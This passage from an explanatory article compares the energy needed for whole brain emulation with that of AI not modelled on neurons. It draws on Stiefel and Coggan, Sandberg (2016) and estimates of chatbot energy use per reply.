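Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They hope to find out by studying worms, flies and fish, adding details to a model and seeing which ones improve it. The result would reduce uncertainty about the energy needed for reverse engineering more than any improvement in chips would.

### AI that doesn't copy neurons

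Stiefel and Coggan apply their equation to all AI, including AI that doesn't copy a brain. They assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only by doing computation of the same complexity at the same rate. They compare this with pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it.

The amount of computation a task takes depends on the method. A simple way to sort a million names compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A better method produces the same list with about 20 million. There is no reason to assume that the brain's method is the best.

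In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) makes this argument about AI in general. Sandberg, who co-wrote an influential 2008 plan for whole brain emulation, accepts that an emulation has to spend energy on simulating billions of neural firings. An AI built from scratch might spend energy only on processing the higher-level ideas that those firings represent. Unless human thinking is the best or easiest way to achieve intelligence in software, he expects such an AI to use different processes, which could be much faster and more compact.

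For example, if a person takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, their brain uses about 1,200 joules. Simulating the brain for that minute the way the Fudan team did would take 5 × 10^10 joules. A chip that just multiplies the numbers needs about 10^-12 joules.

Language is a better test because nobody has a simple formula for it. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. That is 2,160 joules, which a brain uses in a little under two minutes. A person who spent five minutes writing the reply would use 6,000 joules in the brain alone. Agents that work through long tasks use considerably more energy than chatbots, so the comparison may be less favourable to AI for harder work.

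Stiefel and Coggan don't count writing text or finding the way through a maze as evidence of human-level intelligence. They look for the highest human abilities, including acting independently and adapting to new situations. But on their corrected figures, a computer would need 2.4 × 10^16 joules to do five minutes of one brain's work, about ten trillion times what a chatbot uses to write a reply. For their conclusion to hold, the abilities that chatbots lack would have to account for almost all of that difference.
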